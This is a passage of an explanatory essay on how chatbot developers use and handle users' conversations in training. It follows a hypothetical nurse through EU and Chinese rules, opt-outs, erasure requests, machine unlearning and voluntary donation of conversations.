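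### Disclosure rules in the EU and China

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template has a section on user data, where developers state whether they trained on people's interactions with the model or with their other services. In that section of its summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI names ChatGPT and Codex.

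This lets outsiders compare developers, but an individual user learns very little from it. The template has no question about how many conversations a developer used or whether people read them. The summary also appears with the finished model, which is too late to give notice to someone whose chat was already used to train it. The nurse could learn that her message might have been used to train GPT-6 Astra, but not whether it was.

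China regulates the rating work more directly. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require developers to write clear annotation rules, train their annotators and check samples of their work. Developers must also protect what users type, avoid collecting unnecessary personal information, and handle requests to correct or delete it. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee adds that the same person shouldn't both annotate and review data in one task, and that the setting that keeps users' input out of training should be no more than four clicks from the main screen.

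The four-click standard is crude, but an inspector can test it in a minute, unlike a duty to be "transparent". The two rules focus on managing the work and giving users a choice, but neither limits how much of a conversation an annotator may read, so a well-trained annotator in a well-run project would still see the nurse's diagnosis.

In December 2025 China's internet regulator proposed stricter rules for chatbots that imitate human companions. Under the draft, a provider would need a user's separate consent before training on that user's conversations. This would reverse the usual default for the services where people disclose the most.

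### What happens when the nurse withdraws

Suppose the nurse lives in the EU and writes to the chatbot on 1 March. A rater ranks the four answers on 20 March. The developer finishes its reward model in April and releases the new chatbot in June. On 1 July the nurse opts out of having her conversations used for training, and the next day she deletes the conversation.

Turning off training may not affect existing conversations, because OpenAI's opt-out covers only new ones, as Cornelißen notes. Under European law, if the developer relies on legitimate interest, a user can also object to its use of data it already holds, and it must stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. Users may therefore need to write to the company as well as turn off training.

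Deleting a chat does more, because OpenAI has promised to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, except those it keeps for legal or security reasons and those it has already de-identified and separated from the account. The legal exception can be broad. In 2025, a US court made OpenAI keep deleted chats for several months as possible evidence in the New York Times case.

When a user deletes a chat, the copy sent to the rater might remain, because it may fall under the exception for de-identified chats. Its contents could still identify her, in which case it is still personal data and she can ask the company to erase it. The GDPR lets a company decline if it can't tell which record is hers, but she can supply details that help to find it. The exact wording of her message is her best evidence, so she would do better to save a copy and make the request before deleting the original.

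If the developer erases the copy of the conversation, it must normally tell the vendor to erase it too. The instruction should also cover the rater's summary of the user's request and any screenshots in the vendor's monitoring software. These are easy to miss because neither would be stored as a user's conversation.

The ranking "B, D, A, C" reveals nothing about the nurse once her message and the answers are gone, and it is also useless for further training. Her erasure request should therefore cover the four answers, which may mention her epilepsy, and any written comments that repeat it, but the developer has little reason to erase the ranking itself on her account. The ranking is probably the rater's personal data. If the rater asked for it to be erased, the developer could remove it and keep the nurse's message.

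By July the developer may no longer need the reward model, in which case the simplest solution is to delete it. If the model is still in use, the developer can train a new one without her record. Reward models are often much smaller than the chatbot, so retraining is realistic, though not separately for every request.

Removing a record's influence after training is called *machine unlearning*. One exact method splits the training data into groups and trains a separate model on each. Suppose a developer divides 33,000 ranked prompts into 20 equal groups and averages the 20 models' scores. To remove the nurse's prompt, it has to retrain only the model for her group, which takes about 5% of the original work. But if 50 people in random groups withdraw before the next update, about 18 of the 20 models will need retraining on average, which is nearly as much work as starting again. Each small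 model also learns from less data, which may make its scores less accurate.

Retraining the reward model without a user's message doesn't change the chatbot that the old reward model helped to train. To get the chatbot it would have had without that message, the developer would also have to repeat the reinforcement learning and any earlier training stage that used the message. Doing this for one person would be extremely expensive.

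Approximate unlearning takes less computation. A developer might train the model to make her text less probable, while continuing to train it on other material so that it keeps its abilities. It is hard to know when to stop, because her message should end up about as probable as one the model has never seen. If training pushes the probability far below that level, the unusually low figure could itself reveal that her message was in the training data. The message can also remain recoverable, as researchers have brought back supposedly forgotten material by compressing a model's weights or training it a little further.

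Most of these unlearning methods also need the text they are supposed to remove, so a developer that has already deleted the nurse's message would have to ask her to send her diagnosis again. A filter that blocks certain outputs needs the text too, and it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

The law is uncertain at this stage. Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful, and if the model is truly anonymous, it contains no personal data to erase. But if the developer trained unlawfully, regulators may order it to delete the dataset or even the model under the EDPB's Opinion 28/2024. In the US, King and colleagues count three companies that the Federal Trade Commission required to delete both improperly used data and the algorithms built from it, but none was a large developer of language models. A regulator would probably hesitate to destroy a chatbot with hundreds of millions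 of users over one message, so the threat is more credible for systematic violations than for the nurse's case.

For most people, the realistic remedy is exclusion from the next model. When Anthropic introduced a setting in 2025 to control whether chats were used for training, it promised that turning it off would keep stored chats out of future training, but not out of training already under way or models already finished. A company that replaces its chatbot every few months can retire the older models fairly soon, but if it has published their weights, anyone who downloaded them can keep them.

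### Conversations that people choose to give

According to Stanford HAI's summary, King's team recommends that developers train on chats only if users opt in, and that they filter out personal information by default. Donation gives users more control, because they decide whether to share each conversation after seeing what is in it.

ShareLM, which Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend introduced in 2024, has a browser extension that collects volunteers' conversations with various companies' chatbots for a public research dataset. Volunteers can rate whole conversations or single responses, and can delete a conversation before it leaves their computer. This avoids the nurse's problem of withdrawing after her message had already passed through a rater and two models.

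A project like InstructGPT could get enough prompts from volunteers even if very few users agreed to share them. It used about 59,000 customer prompts in training, so one prompt each from one in 15,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million users would have been enough. Current training may well need far more, but even 100 times as many would require only one user in 150.

The right conversations are harder to get because volunteers may hold back the long, distressed exchanges in which sycophancy builds up. A developer could request or pay for particular kinds of conversation, but payment might encourage people to stage what they think the developer wants.

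A public dataset is also harder to withdraw from than a company's private store. ShareLM's maintainers can remove a conversation from their own copy, but not from the computers of everyone who has downloaded it. A developer that collected donations privately could offer more effective withdrawal, but it would have to keep the data from other researchers.

Donation doesn't solve the problem of consent for the people volunteers write about. If the nurse shares her conversation, she consents only for herself, and her manager and colleague have no more say than before. She does have a chance to remove the sentence about the seizure before donating, if she realizes it isn't hers to share.
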